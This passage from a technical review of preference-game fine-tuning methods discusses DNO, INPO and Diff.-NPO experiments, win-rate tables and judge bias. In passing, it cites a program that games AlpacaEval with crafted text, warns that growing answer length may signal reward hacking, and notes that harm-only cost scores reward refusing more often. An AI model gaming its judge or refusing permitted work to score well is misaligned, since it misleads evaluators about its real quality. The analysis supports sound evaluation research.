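Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained with a preference model can overfit to its opponent, and that self-play is needed to prevent this. The difference between round 3 and the control is far too large to be chance, even though the GPT-4o percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 questions. But their method replaces the reference model whenever it replaces the opponent, so self-play also lets the policy move farther from its starting point. Two results suggest that this freedom contributed to the difference. More than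 half of the control's comparisons with the starting model were ties, and in a separate test, keeping the reference fixed made the method much worse.

The experiment supports changing the opponent and the reference during training. It doesn't compare a preference model with a reward model, because the control also trains on pairwise preferences. The cost models measure only harm, so a model would also score better on them by refusing more often.

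Wang and colleagues tested the general ability of Llama-3-8B. Over four rounds, its average on six difficult benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0. It gained 2.8 points on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and lost 1.5 on MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories.

### The same pairs with a different anchor

Hu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with online DPO, though for image generation. For each prompt, the model being trained generates eight images, and five scoring models rank them. The images with the best and worst average ranks become the winner and loser of a training pair. The loss ties the new model partly to the original model and partly to the previous one. Putting all the weight on the original model gives the online DPO loss, and the scores for this setting are identical to the baseline's.

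An equal split did best overall. Averaged over the five scorers, its win rate against the original image generator was 1.5 to 5.0 points higher than online DPO's in all six tests. A moving anchor seems to help, at least under the scorers also used to choose the training pairs. But for SDXL, the larger of the two generators, Diff.-NPO was behind online DPO in all three tests on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

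INPO's squared loss also performed much worse than the logistic loss in this experiment. INPO's fixed target assumes that the judge's verdict is random, so that a response preferred 60% of the time wins 60% of its comparisons. Hu and colleagues point out that choosing the best and worst of eight images by rank breaks this assumption.

### A re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization

In Rosset and colleagues' largest original run, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo. In 2024, Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the practical version of the method and ran it on two other models. They used three rounds instead of six and about a tenth as many prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote one response and rated it alongside five from the model in training. GPT-4o also judged the trained models on AlpacaEval, and the results below compare their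 responses with its own.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, start | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| Round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
| Round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| Mistral 7B, start | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 2,424 |
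| Round 2 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |
| Offline DPO | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1,465 |

After three rounds, the Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. Its length-controlled win rate was higher than that of Llama 3.1 70B (41.4%), a model nearly nine times as large. Both models also improved against the older GPT-4-0613. Llama rose from 49.6% to 70.2%, but Mistral slipped from 38.7% in round 2 to 38.2% in round 3, while its answers grew by another 2,100 characters.

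DNO's lead over offline DPO, 8.3 points for Llama, doesn't isolate the effect of the game because the training data also differed. Offline DPO learned from older responses by other models, while DNO used fresh samples and new responses from GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues say the missing control is offline DPO trained on the pairs from DNO's first round with the same number of updates. Their SPPO and online DPO runs finished below the starting model, at 31.3% and 29.9%. They tuned only the learning rate for these methods and draw no conclusions from the runs.

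### Which parts of DNO mattered

In a separate set of Llama runs, Tsai and colleagues removed or changed one part of the procedure at a time.

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's response wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
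| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Removing GPT-4o's responses lowers the length-adjusted win rate by 6.9 points, to the level of offline DPO, but lowers the raw win rate by only 0.9 points. The adjustment is meant to stop models from gaining by writing more, yet the only run whose score it raises is the one with the longest answers. This is also true against GPT-4-0613. Tsai and colleagues say they haven't validated the adjustment for answers this long, so the size of these effects is doubtful.

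The evidence that dropping earlier pairs lowers scores is stronger. The run without them started from a model with extra supervised fine-tuning, and the matching run that kept them scored 9.9 points higher after adjustment and 3.5 points higher before it.

The number of responses sampled from the model made little difference. With one, three, five and seven samples per prompt, the length-controlled win rates were 44.9%, 46.0%, 43.9% and 44.2%. With a single sample, every training pair contains a GPT-4o response, so the gain in this setup did not require comparisons between two of the model's own responses, which are central to self-play. The model may have learned mostly from comparing its responses with GPT-4o's.

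Raising the minimum rating gap from one to five points changed the result by at most 2.4 percentage points, even though it cut the number of training pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. But all the runs in this test scored lower than the full procedure above. The run with the default gap of two points reached 37.7%, compared with 43.9% and 45.3% for the two other runs with that gap. The 37.7% run used different scripts and a cap on training steps, so the three aren't exact repeats. Still, they differ by as much as the variants in the table do, and Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

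### GPT-4o as teacher, judge and opponent

Because GPT-4o had several roles, these results may be affected by self-preference bias. GPT-4o wrote the winning response in 23% to 67% of the training pairs, depending on the round. Tsai and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues that measured how much judges favor models trained on data from related models. The average effect was about 24% when the judge had also generated the training data, and about 3% to 9% when the judge and the data generator only belonged to the same family. These figures come from other experiments, so they can't be used to correct the results here.

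Tsai and colleagues also trained with open-weight models as raters. With Llama 3.1 70B as the rater, the smaller Llama model reached 40.1%, a gain 62% as large as the one it made with GPT-4o. With Mistral Large, the Mistral model's gain was 82% as large as with GPT-4o. These results suggest that the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings. They don't rule out favoritism, because GPT-4o was still the judge and Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote the teacher's responses in these runs.

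High scores can also come from exploiting the judge. Tsai and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a program reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by returning the same specially crafted text for every prompt. They don't claim their models learned anything similar, but they note that reward hacking would produce a pattern of answers growing longer.

The full procedure took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 processors. Tsai and colleagues didn't run PPO or GRPO, so it is unclear what reward-based training would have achieved with the same resources.

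### Human raters, cyclic preferences and released models

All the results in this section's tables come from automatic judges or standard benchmarks, and Tsai and colleagues state that they ran no human study. AlpacaEval's length-controlled rankings have a 0.98 correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but that figure applies to the default judge and opponent, and both Tsai and colleagues and Wu and colleagues changed the judge. A benchmark can also rank unrelated models correctly but fail to distinguish between versions of one model that were all trained to score well with similar judges.

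The experiments tabulated here also don't test how the methods handle cyclic preferences, as Tsai and colleagues acknowledge of their own study. Most of them take their labels from scores, ratings or rankings. Magnetic Preference Optimization used pairwise models that could represent cycles, but its main results don't separate prompts with cyclic preferences from the rest. An experimenter could adapt the three-option test of Swamy and colleagues by collecting a few fixed answers to each prompt and keeping only the prompts on which raters' preferences form a cycle. They could then train one policy on win rates and another on fitted scores. With so few answers, they could compute the Nash policy and each trained policy's exploitability exactly.

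Wu and colleagues name InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as widely deployed systems built with reward-based RLHF, but give no such example for the preference game. The studies tabulated here fine-tune existing open-weight models as experiments and don't document the training of a commercial product. Tsai and colleagues found no public implementation of the practical version of DNO and no earlier independent re-implementation.
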